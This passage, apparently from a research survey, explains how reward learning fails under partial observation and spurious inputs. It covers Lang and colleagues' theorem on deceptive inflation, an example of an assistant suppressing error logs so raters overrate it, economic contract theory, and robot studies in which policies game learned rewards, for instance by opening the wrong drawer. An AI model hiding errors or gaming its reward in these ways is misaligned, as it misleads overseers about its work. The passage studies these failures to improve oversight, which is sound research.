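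This makes the theorem more a way to classify failures than to predict them. It doesn't give their size, and its definitions cover more than their names suggest. When trusting raters teach the assistant to skip NumPy, the policy formally counts as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, because the raters no longer underestimate a quiet success. Skipping a task isn't "overjustifying" it in the ordinary sense. The result also extends to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

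Raters cannot always prevent the problem by choosing more cleverly. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions in which no pattern of choices by the raters makes the agent strictly prefer the best action. That action usually leads to a good outcome but occasionally to a mediocre one. The second leads to a bad outcome that looks identical to the good one, and the third leads to the mediocre outcome, which the raters recognise. If the raters favour the ambiguous observation, the agent takes the second action, because it produces that observation every time. If they favour the observation of the mediocre outcome, the agent takes the third.

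The failure disappears if the raters know the agent's exact policy, understand its environment and reason perfectly. They could then calculate how well the policy does on average and rate it correctly without observing anything. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it shows how much of the problem comes from beliefs that stay fixed while the policy changes.

### When a mask is safe from manipulation

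A hidden variable that the agent can't change can still distort training if the agent can change the evidence about it. In another of their examples, an episode starts in one of several states at random, and the raters can't tell a bad start from a better one. After a bad start, the agent could collect an extra reward, but the resulting record would reveal how the episode began. If the start is bad enough, training teaches the agent to give up the reward to keep the bad start hidden.

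An explicit mask raises the same issue even if the raters see everything. Suppose designers remove the weather from the input to a delivery robot's reward model. The model will then tend to score each visible description by the average outcome of the training episodes that match it, much as a rater with a fixed belief would. If clean wheels went with dry weather and undamaged parcels in training, the robot may earn a higher score by wiping its wheels.

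A mask is therefore safe from manipulation only if the agent can't affect which facts reach the scorer or what those facts suggest about the hidden ones. The black rectangle that Christiano and colleagues placed over the score in Atari games meets the first requirement, because the player can't move the score elsewhere on the screen. The installation log fails it, because the assistant decides which errors appear in the log.

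Even a mask that the agent can't manipulate may remove useful information. If the delivery robot should cover parcels when it rains, a reward model that doesn't observe the weather can't distinguish useful covering from wasted effort.

### Correcting for the raters' belief

If designers know what raters believe after each observation, they can fit a return function that would lead people with those beliefs to make the recorded choices. By Theorem 5.2, if comparisons are unlimited and the model of the raters is correct, the choices determine the true return up to a constant and what Lang and colleagues call the **ambiguity**. The ambiguity consists of all changes to the return function that average to zero under the raters' belief after every possible observation and can be written as a sum of rewards for individual states.

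The CUDA example has such an ambiguity because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If raters consider the two cases equally likely, their choices determine only the average of the two values, which is 10. Both values could be 10, but a normal success could also be worth −80 and one with errors suppressed 100. A reward model with the second pair of values would teach the assistant to suppress errors, even though the model describes the raters' beliefs correctly.

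In the NumPy example, the ratings leave no ambiguity about the values of the outcomes. The logs that raters interpret correctly establish the value of stopping after Python. The silent log's rating is a known mixture of that value and the value of a quiet success, so subtraction gives the latter.

Theorem 5.4 covers designers who know the raters' beliefs only approximately. If there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes an error in the inferred return that is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality can be large when the raters' beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity, so in practice designers may need to know those beliefs very accurately.

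Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of the two installation tasks. They simulated a rater, gave the learning procedure the exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of episodes, and calculated the best policy for the resulting reward. Standard training missed the truly optimal policy in all four versions, and the corrected method found it in three. In the fourth, the CUDA task with even odds, the assistant still hid its errors because of the ambiguity. One of the three successes also had an ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. In another of their examples, some return functions that fit the choices lead to worse policies than standard training does.

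These tests confirm the arithmetic on tiny problems with a rater who behaves exactly as the model assumes. Real people don't have a probability for every possible history of a computer system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a more practical version, which describes a belief by how strongly the rater thinks the behaviour showed each feature on a list. If a rater approves of a robot hand that only appears to hold a ball, the approval should then count in favour of holding the ball. This work is also theoretical, and designers still have to find out what the rater believed.

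Other remedies give raters more information about what happened. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap ratings of partial records with a smaller number of expensive ratings of full ones, or letting raters question the agent. The second option would require a way to get truthful answers from the agent, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

### Any informative signal can improve a contract

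Economists have studied a similar problem with employers and workers. An employer (the "principal") wants a worker (the "agent") to make an effort but can observe only output, which depends on effort and luck. Paying by output encourages effort but exposes the worker to risk, for which the employer has to compensate them. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when the employer should add a second signal, such as a supervisor's report, to the contract.

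His answer was that a signal has value if and only if it is informative, meaning that it adds something about effort that output alone does not reveal. If x is output, y the signal and a effort, the signal is useless only when the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

When effort appears only in the factor that contains output, anyone who knows the output learns nothing more about effort from the signal. Otherwise, if the signal is free, some contract that uses it makes both sides better off, however noisy the signal is.

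Evidence about luck can be informative in this sense. Holmström describes a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. The machine may stop because a part he maintains fails or because a part he can't control fails. An employer who knows which part failed should pay him more for the same running time if it was the part he can't control. By this logic, removing the weather from the delivery robot's reward model discards valuable information.

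The result depends on assumptions that limit the comparison with reward models. The contract includes the output the employer wants, so the worker cannot sacrifice a hidden good to produce it. The employer knows how effort affects the probabilities and designs the best possible pay schedule. Holmström notes that an informative signal may not help if the employer considers only certain contracts, such as linear ones. His proof also finds the worker's choice of effort by considering only small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) derives a different condition that also accounts for large changes.

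The worker's dislike of risk does not carry over to most trained policies. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a policy needs no compensation for the risk of an unlucky score, though noise in the scores can slow learning. A bigger obstacle to applying the theorem is that it assumes an optimal contract. An employer who designs the best contract can ignore a useless signal, but a reward model fitted to limited data may give it weight, as the wide model did with the lamp. The theorem therefore supports giving a designer more information but doesn't show that adding inputs improves a learned reward.

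*Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates* (Bonham and Riggs-Cragun, 2021) presents a later model that comes closer to an agent that searches hard for high scores, because the agent chooses the joint distribution of all signals, including ones that can't enter the contract. The best contract then pays according to a weighted sum of estimates, one for each item the principal values, using the principal's own weights. Those weights don't depend on how precise a measure is or how sensitive it is to the agent's actions. For a reward model, this suggests choosing inputs for what they reveal about the results people want.

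### Weaker rewards when some tasks go unmeasured

Measures of output miss much of the work that employers value. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how his research moved from narrow models of performance pay to ones in which employees have several tasks. The central paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* by Holmström and Milgrom (1991), opens with the example of a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test results. The tests measure basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking, so a bonus may draw effort away from both.

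If the measured task can be assessed without error, the best bonus per unit of it is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's cost of effort, is how much effort leaves the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If both tasks are worth 1 and each unit added to the measured task takes half a unit from the other, the best bonus is 0.5. If it takes a full unit, the best bonus is zero. If effort on one task makes effort on the other easier, the ratio is negative and the bonus should exceed 1. Measurement error and the teacher's risk aversion bring the bonus closer to zero.

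Holmström and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can be best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a job done without care is worthless. Any bonus for speed leads the builder to put all their effort into speed. With a fixed wage, the builder still does as much work as they would do willingly and divides it between speed and care as the homeowner asks.

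This does not contradict the 1979 result, in which the employer could put the valued output into the contract. Here, part of that output can't be measured at all. A usable measure of care would still help, and it would also make a bonus for speed safer.

The advice applies to training only if the agent does something useful without the reward. A pretrained language model usually does, so developers can weaken the incentive by strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model or by stopping training early. Without that penalty, halving all the scores would achieve nothing, because the same policy would still score highest. A robot that starts with random movements would remain useless if the reward were withheld.

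The basic multitask model describes a worker who shifts effort between tasks, but a worker can also falsify the measures. Holmström and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. Her cheating is closer to deceptive inflation, because the scores made the pupils' skills look better than they were.

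### When watching the action makes it worse

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) studies what an evaluator gains by watching how an expert works as well as the results, when the expert wants to appear able. Its worked example can be put in terms of a fund manager who bets on whether a market will rise or fall, when both are equally likely. Half of all managers are able. They always recognise a coming rise, but can only guess before a fall. The others always guess. Managers don't know which kind they are, and each cares only about how able the investors think they are.

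Suppose the investors see both the bet and the result, and expect managers to follow their own judgement. If the market rises, they conclude that a manager who bet on a fall is not able, and their estimate that a manager who bet on a rise is able increases from 1/2 to 2/3. If the market falls, they learn nothing from either bet. Betting on a rise therefore sometimes helps a manager's reputation and never hurts it, so managers will make that bet whatever their judgement, and they will be right half the time.

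If the investors see only whether the bet succeeded, success raises their estimate to 3/5 and failure lowers it to 2/5. Managers then do best by following their judgement, and they are right 5/8 of the time. The investors get better decisions and learn more about who is able.

Hiding the action helps only when one judgement reflects much better on the expert than the other. In this example, the problem disappears if able managers also recognise at least three-quarters of coming falls. Revealing their bets then leaves their behaviour unchanged and gives the investors more information. Prat also finds that principals can safely observe actions more often when they are more likely to observe the consequences, because the prospect of visible failure discourages experts from merely doing what looks clever.

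*Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden) shows that observing the consequences of an expert's action can also leave the principal worse off. It can make the expert more likely to choose the action that is probably correct, even when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. For instance, an expert judged on being right might dismiss an unlikely danger that would be disastrous if it were real.

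Perfect reasoning doesn't protect Prat's investors in the way it protected the ideal raters of Lang and colleagues. Those raters know the agent's policy, even when it changes, and rate that policy's expected return. The investors know what strategy to expect but can't see when a manager departs from it, and the manager's reward is their opinion of the manager's ability. Prat also assumes that the investors can't make pay depend on results, whereas Holmström's employer can.

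A trained policy has no career concerns, so the result does not apply when its reward comes directly from measured outcomes. The result becomes relevant when raters or a reward model reward the policy for acting as a competent agent would be expected to. This may happen when training grades a language model's written reasoning as well as its answer. The policy can then get more reward by choosing steps that look competent, even when it has other information that points to a better choice.

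## Robot experiments that add or remove a reward model's inputs

A reward can fail because of what it leaves out, as the theorems show, or because of what it includes, as in the lamp example. Neither the theorems nor the example shows how trained reward models behave in practice. Tien and colleagues ran the first systematic study of the problem, training reward models for simulated robots and varying what they observed. Their three main tasks were reaching, where a two-jointed arm brings its fingertip to a target; feeding a patient with a spoon; and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

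Each task had a hand-written true reward. Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on it and then made that policy act at random anywhere from none to all of the time, which produced 324 recordings of widely varying quality. The true reward, rather than a person, picked the better recording in each of the 52,326 possible pairs, so the comparisons contained no mistakes. The reward model observed everything that the true reward depended on. They then trained a new policy on the reward model's scores for a million steps.

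| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward | Learned score of the first policy | Learned score of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the learned reward gives the worse policy the higher score in all three tasks, so a better policy search would not have helped.

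High test accuracy did not prevent this because the test pairs came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training pairs, while the new policy could behave differently. The reaching arm folded up and spun at high speed. The reward model had correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below those of a successful reach, but it had not been trained on very fast spinning. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6 to 60 per cent at feeding, but only from 4 to 10 per cent at reaching and from 0 to 1 per cent at scratching.

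### Removing irrelevant inputs

Eight of the thirteen inputs to the reaching model were z variables. The true reward depends only on the distance from fingertip to target and on joint torque, but the model also observed joint angles, joint speeds and the target's position. In the training recordings, joint speed had a very slight positive correlation with reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight.

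A small weight does little harm while the input stays within its usual range, but training searches for extreme values that raise the reward. Suppose each unit of speed is worth 0.1 points. An arm that moves at speed 2 gains only 0.2 points, but one that spins at speed 50 gains 5, perhaps more than it could ever gain by reaching the target.

When Tien and colleagues deleted all eight irrelevant inputs, the reaching policy improved drastically. When they deleted only some, performance fell almost linearly with the number that remained. This is the most direct evidence that restricting a reward model's inputs can protect it from spurious features. The deletions also slightly raised accuracy on held-out pairs, so the recordings contained some evidence that speed was irrelevant, which the model with all the inputs had not fully used.

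The same treatment did not help with feeding. In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between spoon and mouth, which is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other, distinguished good recordings from bad ones almost as well as the distance did. The model learned that further in that direction was better, and the robot pushed the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. The misleading cue was part of an x variable, and a designer can't delete the spoon's position relative to the mouth from a feeding reward. A mask only controls whether an input reaches the model, not how the model uses it.

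### Hiding the food

The food-spilling robot mentioned earlier comes from the opposite test, in which Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's inputs. The robot's success rate fell from 97 per cent to 4 per cent. A policy that also could not observe the food still succeeded when trained on the true reward, which fell when food dropped, so the failure came from the reward model's missing inputs.

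(The 97 per cent and the 60 per cent in the table come from different set-ups. Measurements of how far each policy strayed from the training recordings match those from runs with a larger reward network, which probably explains the gap, since larger networks did help at feeding when there was plenty of data.)

Hiding the food did more damage than the vase example would suggest, because it made the model rely more on spurious variables. In the vase example, the narrow model's reward did not depend on the vase, and it weighted everything else correctly. Here the comparisons did depend on the food, and the model fit them using its remaining inputs. It put too much weight on one component of the distance to the mouth, and it also gave weight to a joint angle and two components of the robot's action that had no bearing on the true reward.

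This complicates the choice between giving a reward model more inputs and giving it fewer. The model that could not observe the food still received the irrelevant inputs, so the result doesn't show how well a model with neither would have done. That model would have had fewer false cues to rely on, but it would still have had to fit the same comparisons without being able to detect a spill.

### Better data as an alternative to a mask

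Fresh comparisons could in principle correct the wide model in the lamp example. Tien and colleagues tested a similar approach in a preliminary experiment. After each round of training, they took ten recordings of the latest policy, compared them with one another and with all the old ones, and resumed training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy was still poor.

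They also tried to keep the policy close to familiar behaviour. A second network estimated how far the policy had strayed from the training recordings, and training subtracted a penalty based on that estimate. The policy learned to exploit the second network too, and the results got worse. The penalty used by chatbot developers is less vulnerable to this because they can calculate it from the probabilities that the old and new models give to an answer, without a learned estimate.

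When a simulated rater sometimes chose the worse recording, test accuracy stayed high, but the trained policies did much worse. The drop in performance was particularly large when the reward model also had irrelevant inputs. Real raters make more mistakes than a simulated one that uses the true reward, so the figures in the table may well be optimistic.

Results are more encouraging on a simpler set of tasks. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds, each with a false cue. In three of them, the agent has to walk to a goal square while holding a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stands still. In most recordings, the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, so calm water is a reliable sign of arrival. A reward model that learns to reward calm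 water will therefore reward the agent for standing still anywhere.

Whether that happened varied from run to run. In the version with a strip of lava to cross, ordinary preference training earned an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8, because the reward model learned the real goal in some runs and the water in others. Chen and colleagues' method chooses which recordings the rater ranks next by how much the answer would reduce the reward model's uncertainty. It also places the recordings in a single order from best to worst, so one answer implies many others. This method earned an average return of 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. In a separate series of 25 runs per method, ordinary training failed six times and the new method twice, a difference that could still be chance (p = 0.08).

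Ordinary training also worked when given enough comparisons. It still failed in some runs with 900 and became as consistent as the new method only at 1,500, five times as many questions as the simulated rater had answered under the new method. If correcting for a single false cue in a tiny grid world takes that many comparisons, it is not surprising that a robot with dozens of inputs still relies on false cues.

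Chen and colleagues did not try a mask. Deleting the water from the reward model's inputs would remove the false cue from three of their tasks with no drawback. In another task, the goal is nearly always in the same place during training but can be anywhere during testing, so the model may learn to reward the usual place. A mask can't help with this task, just as it couldn't with the feeding robot, because the model needs to know where the agent and the goal are.

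### Inputs at the right level

Tien and colleagues could not get the robot to learn to scratch, even by combining several remedies. They supplied more comparisons and a larger network, deleted the irrelevant inputs, kept the preferences free of mistakes and made sure that everything relevant was visible.

A scratch counts if the tool touches the right spot, has moved more than a set distance since its last contact and presses no harder than a set limit. The reward model received all the values needed to determine this, including some from the previous moment. When Tien and colleagues added an input recording whether a scratch had just taken place, performance improved drastically. They suspect that the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout a recording before it learns a relation among many variables that each matter only in certain circumstances.

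So a variable can be relevant and visible to the model and still be of little use to it. The x, z and u notation doesn't capture this, because it describes which information the model receives but not the form of that information. For the same reason, plain distance to the mouth might have been a better input than signed difference in the feeding task. But the remedy required somebody to know what a scratch was and write code to detect it, which is much of what reward learning was meant to avoid.

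### Masks written by a language model

Tien and colleagues knew which inputs were irrelevant because they had the formula for the true reward. In a kitchen nobody has that formula, and recent work hands the decision to a language model. The mug-carrying robot of Hwang and colleagues is the most thorough example for rewards. The 19 numbers in its state are:

- 3 for the position of the robot's hand
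- 9 for the hand's rotation
- 3 for the position of the person
- 3 for the position of the laptop
- 1 for the height of the table

GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, receives this list with an instruction and returns a mask m, where m_j is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop and marks the other 13 numbers as irrelevant. An explicit mask sets those 13 to zero, while the invariance penalty adds a term to the training loss:

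penalty = average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) × | r(s with noise added to number j) − r(s) |

total loss = misfit to the demonstrations + λ × penalty

The factor (1 − m_j) removes the penalty for relevant numbers. The noise is random, between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of invariance relative to fitting the demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 on a real robot.

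The reward model in the experiment was a neural network, but the effect is easier to work out for a reward that is a weighted sum of its inputs. Noise of size ε in input j changes such a reward by w_j × ε, so the average penalty per state for an input marked irrelevant is half the absolute value of w_j. If the input matches the demonstrations only through a weak coincidence, the penalty drives its weight to zero. The demonstrations can still override a mistaken mask when they contain a pattern strong and consistent enough to outweigh the penalty.

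The simulated users cared about up to five features of the robot's path: its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the tilt of the mug. A user could want more of a feature, want less of it or ignore it, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the user who ignores everything. Hwang and colleagues measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two unfamiliar paths.

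With perfect masks, both methods beat a model that received the instruction but no mask. The model without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the invariance penalty, and the explicit mask needed up to a third more than the penalty. With the language model's own masks, the penalty still gave steady gains, but the explicit mask did poorly, especially as demonstrations accumulated. The explicit mask's trouble with larger numbers of demonstrations fits the vase example, where no number of comparisons could make up for the missing input.

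### When the mask drops something relevant

People often give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" or just "Table". Hwang and colleagues therefore had a second language model, GPT-5, compare the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and rewrite the instruction to explain the difference. If the robot's path bent round the laptop, "Stay away" became "Stay away from the laptop". The rewrites were right 76 per cent of the time. The researchers then checked the masks that each kind of instruction produced.

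| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |

Precision is the share of the numbers kept by the mask that are truly relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that the mask keeps. If six numbers are relevant and the mask keeps eight, including five of those six, precision is 5/8 and recall is 5/6. If the missing number is the laptop's sideways position, a reward model with an explicit mask can't tell whether a mug passes over the keyboard or well to the side.

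Low precision means that the mask leaves in z variables, which can become spurious features. Recall below 1 means that it has dropped relevant inputs, turning x variables into u variables. Clarifying the instruction removed many irrelevant inputs, but recall fell slightly, from 0.910 to 0.882, so about one relevant input in eight was now missing. The drop is about as large as the measurement uncertainty and may be noise. Still, clarification clearly did not fix recall, even though the paper's caption describes all the measures as improved.

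Clarified instructions helped every method on preferences that the reward model had not trained on. The invariance penalty with clarified instructions did best, with a win rate 21 per cent higher than that of the model with no mask and ambiguous instructions. The penalty apparently still works when the mask misses some relevant inputs, but a designer who deletes inputs should put recall first, even if the mask then keeps some irrelevant ones.

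The perfect recall for clear instructions may not hold in harder cases. These tests used six simple preferences, each about a single feature. When a user cares about the laptop, the table and the tilt of the mug, there are more features the language model could miss.

### Choosing from a fixed list of paths

Hwang and colleagues relied most on agreement with the true reward on pairs of unfamiliar paths, a measure close to the test accuracy in the study by Tien and colleagues. In that study, a reward model could rank 93 per cent of pairs correctly and still produce a robot that almost never scratched. A good score on this measure is necessary, but it is weak evidence of how a policy will behave once it starts searching for high reward.

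Hwang and colleagues also tested learned rewards on a real robot. Two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers then used the learned reward to choose a path from a recorded set, and measured how much true reward was lost compared with the best choice. The loss was 45 per cent smaller with the language model's masks than with no masks, and 59 per cent smaller with perfect masks. But every recorded path was a sensible human demonstration, so a reward model that wrongly gave spinning a high reward would have had no spinning path to choose.

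The penalty teaches the model to ignore irrelevant numbers by disturbing them one at a time, by a limited amount, around states from the demonstrations. A trained policy could change several numbers at once and by much more, reaching states where the model hasn't been trained to ignore them. An explicit mask avoids this problem because a deleted number can't affect the score in any state, but the language model's mistakes about what to delete create blind spots. The experiment doesn't show whether a policy would exploit either weakness. Experiments that train policies against scores computed from video come closer to testing this.

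The simulated users' instructions also covered everything they cared about, so a correct mask hid nothing relevant. A real user who asks a robot to keep away from the laptop presumably also minds if it knocks over a vase, but would not think to mention it. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of ignoring irrelevant inputs quite well, but it could hardly have detected the harm of ignoring inputs that users care about and don't mention.

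### Adding features and asking about them

Other methods start with a reward that uses few features and add more. In ALGAE, Peng and colleagues give a language model two paths: a person's demonstration and the path that scores highest under the robot's current reward. They ask it for one feature that explains the difference. The language model then writes code to compute that feature, the robot learns new weights, and the cycle repeats until the two paths are close enough.

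In one test, a robot arm had to carry coffee to a new destination without passing over a laptop. On a scale where 0 is the worst path and 1 the best, ALGAE scored 0.90. A reward learned from all 97 numbers in the state scored 0.40, barely above the 0.37 for a path picked at random. A language model that proposed every feature at once, without comparing paths, scored 0.53, partly because it listed many irrelevant features. When the arm had to keep clear of a person, ALGAE did about as well as a language model that wrote the entire reward (0.66 against 0.67). ALGAE also used information that no real robot would have, because it decided when to stop looking for features by comparing the paths on the true features.

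Three related methods mask what the policy observes and leave the reward alone. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, used GPT-4 to decide which objects and colours mattered for a task and blanked out the rest of the image. The resulting policies did about as well as those based on lists that 18 people had compiled by hand, and the method took much less of people's time. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, extended this to unstated preferences. If a person steers the robot straight over a shirt on the floor but around a drill, the language model may infer that the user wants to protect electronics, and the robot then avoids a laptop as well. If the language model can't settle on an explanation, it asks the user. The improvement was statistically significant in only four of nine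 simulated tasks. *TransMASK* (2026) learns from the demonstrations what to discard. All three methods train policies to copy people, so a bad mask may hide information the robot needs, but it doesn't reward the robot for doing harm.

The method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the most recent successor to ALGAE, can both add and remove inputs to the reward. It distinguishes feature sets that are incomplete, include something irrelevant or describe the right thing at the wrong level. After a complaint such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance to the laptop as a feature, generalise it to all electronics and mask a feature about a bowl. In small navigation tasks, ALGAE, which can only add features, scored 1.00 when a feature was missing and 0.95 when there was one too many, but 0.59 when an existing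 feature was too specific. The surplus feature probably did little harm because the reward was a simple weighted sum with very few terms. Describing a feature at the wrong level did much more harm, as it did with the scratching robot.

The masking step is somewhat questionable because it can create a new blind spot while fixing another. A complaint about a laptop is weak evidence that the user has stopped caring about the bowl, yet a language model may interpret it that way. The user can complain again, but only after something has gone wrong with the bowl.

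Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, try to find the gap before it causes trouble. If a person carries a cup past a laptop at a different distance each time, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy keeping the cup level. They express this by giving each feature two numbers:

P(path) ∝ exp( Σ_i β_i × θ_i × φ_i(path) )

Here φ_i is the value of feature i, θ_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. When β_i is zero, θ_i drops out of the formula, so every value of θ_i fits the demonstrations equally well. The robot looks for features that varied more than they would have if the person had been controlling them, reports which ones it is uncertain about, and requests new demonstrations made with those features in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real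 arm, the robot recovered the true reward better with these targeted requests than with random ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to direct people's attention when they compare paths.

Asking the user can also miss features that matter. A language model first narrows the candidates to features that people are likely to care about, because irrelevant features also vary a lot and questions about them would waste the user's time. The robot is therefore unlikely to ask about anything the language model rates as unimportant. It may also overlook a feature that stayed constant only because it could not vary in that room, since the robot can mistake the lack of variation for careful control.

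### Choosing inputs by hand

Designers still pick the inputs for many rewards by hand, often by trial and error. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers a procedure instead. The designer lists the goals of a task and keeps asking why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". Each basic goal then gets at least one measurable outcome, such as the length of a trip in seconds. Next, the designer draws a graph of which outcomes cause which, and an algorithm picks the cheapest set of measurements that covers everything on the list. People's choices between invented trips determine the weights.

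An outcome counts as covered if the reward measures it directly or if all of its causes are covered. Covering an outcome through its causes saves money, but it can omit relevant variables. Suppose the designer of the mug robot decides that a broken vase has two causes, the robot's route and its speed. Measuring both costs less than installing a sensor on the vase, so the algorithm leaves the vase out. If the robot can also break the vase by swinging its elbow, and the graph doesn't include elbows, the vase still counts as covered even though the reward can't detect that kind of break.

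The scratching experiment is another reason for caution, because the reward model had access to the causes of a successful scratch but failed to learn from them until it received the outcome itself. Shi and Knox use a weighted sum of terms, which makes this problem worse. If a vase breaks only when the robot is both close and fast, separate weights on closeness and speed cannot single out that combination unless the designer adds a term for it.

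When an agent could game the measures, they advise using several at once, chosen so that gaming them all would require behaving much as the designer wanted. This is a sensible argument for a wider reward. But they report no experiments, and the framework's guarantee of full coverage holds only if the designer's graph is correct.

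## Robot policies trained against a camera-based reward

Masking state variables requires a numerical description of the scene, but outside the laboratory a robot often has only its cameras. Newer reward models therefore score video. They take a few frames of an attempt and a text instruction, and return a number. Their input includes everything visible in those frames.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name to grade a robot's finished attempts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). Most robot recordings show successes, so they created examples of failure by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot counts as a failed attempt to clean the pot. When they used the model's grades to train a real robot arm to open a drawer, the arm's success rate rose from 10 to 80 per cent, compared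 with 90 per cent when a person scored the attempts.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a robot had to take a bowl from a dish rack on a cluttered table, RoboReward often gave it full marks for picking up something else. Of the 51 attempts RoboReward marked as successful during training, 45 had failed. The paper's own model, also called Robometer, marked 18 attempts as successful, all correctly. Its training data consisted of more than a million recordings, including pairs in which one recording showed a robot doing a different task from the one in the instruction, and the model had to score that recording zero.

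Robometer therefore seemed to solve the wrong-object problem. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training policies on both models' scores and measuring the robots' behavior from the simulator's record of object positions, which neither reward model received.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

In the main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the arm fails the task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1 per cent.

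Each training run consisted of 40 rounds of 126 attempts. Robometer received eight frames from each attempt, and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. Control runs instead used the simulator's completion signal, which measures how far open the middle drawer was at the end. Luo and colleagues then tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions. The table gives changes in percentage points, and its last column counts every attempt that pulled out the upper drawer by more than 20 mm, including successful attempts.

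| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failure | Upper drawer opened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | **+10.9** | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | **+11.6** | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | **+11.1** | +15.0 |
| Completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |
| Re-rendered Robometer (the repair below) | +14.1 | +1.9 | +4.7 |

Successes and wrong-object failures both increased in all five Robometer runs. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 points more than under the completion signal, with a margin of 3.8, and a second batch of runs gave a similar result. The published recipe rewards progress at every step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed 0.6 in 89 per cent of the wrong-object failures but only 73 per cent of the successes.

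A developer watching the success rate would have seen steady improvement. Reward hacking is often easier to notice than this. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), for example, the score from a vision-language model rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

The new wrong-object failures came mostly from attempts that had previously failed in some other way. In a second drawer study, which began from a different policy, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after Robometer training. Across five runs, 302 of the other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. (That policy had already trained on scores from both reward models, so it is weaker evidence about what happens from a clean start.)

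The effect carried over when Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a real arm, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3 per cent of trials for the starting policy, 24.2 per cent after Robometer training and 10.0 per cent after training on the completion signal. The gap between the last two is 14.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the gap quite uncertain. The success rate rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and 20.0 per cent with the completion signal.

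### Why the accuracy check passed

A standard test of a reward model is how often it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer did so 85 per cent of the time, which looks respectable. But the failures were of two kinds. Against the 352 attempts that failed in other ways, mostly by achieving very little, successes came out ahead 91.4 per cent of the time. Against the 72 wrong-object failures the figure was 53.9 per cent, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of failure was:

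(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

The rarer kind of failure carries only a sixth of the weight in the overall figure, so that figure could stay high even if the reward model ranked almost all of those failures above successes. In the second drawer study, successes outscored wrong-object failures only 37 per cent of the time, yet the overall figure was 81 per cent.

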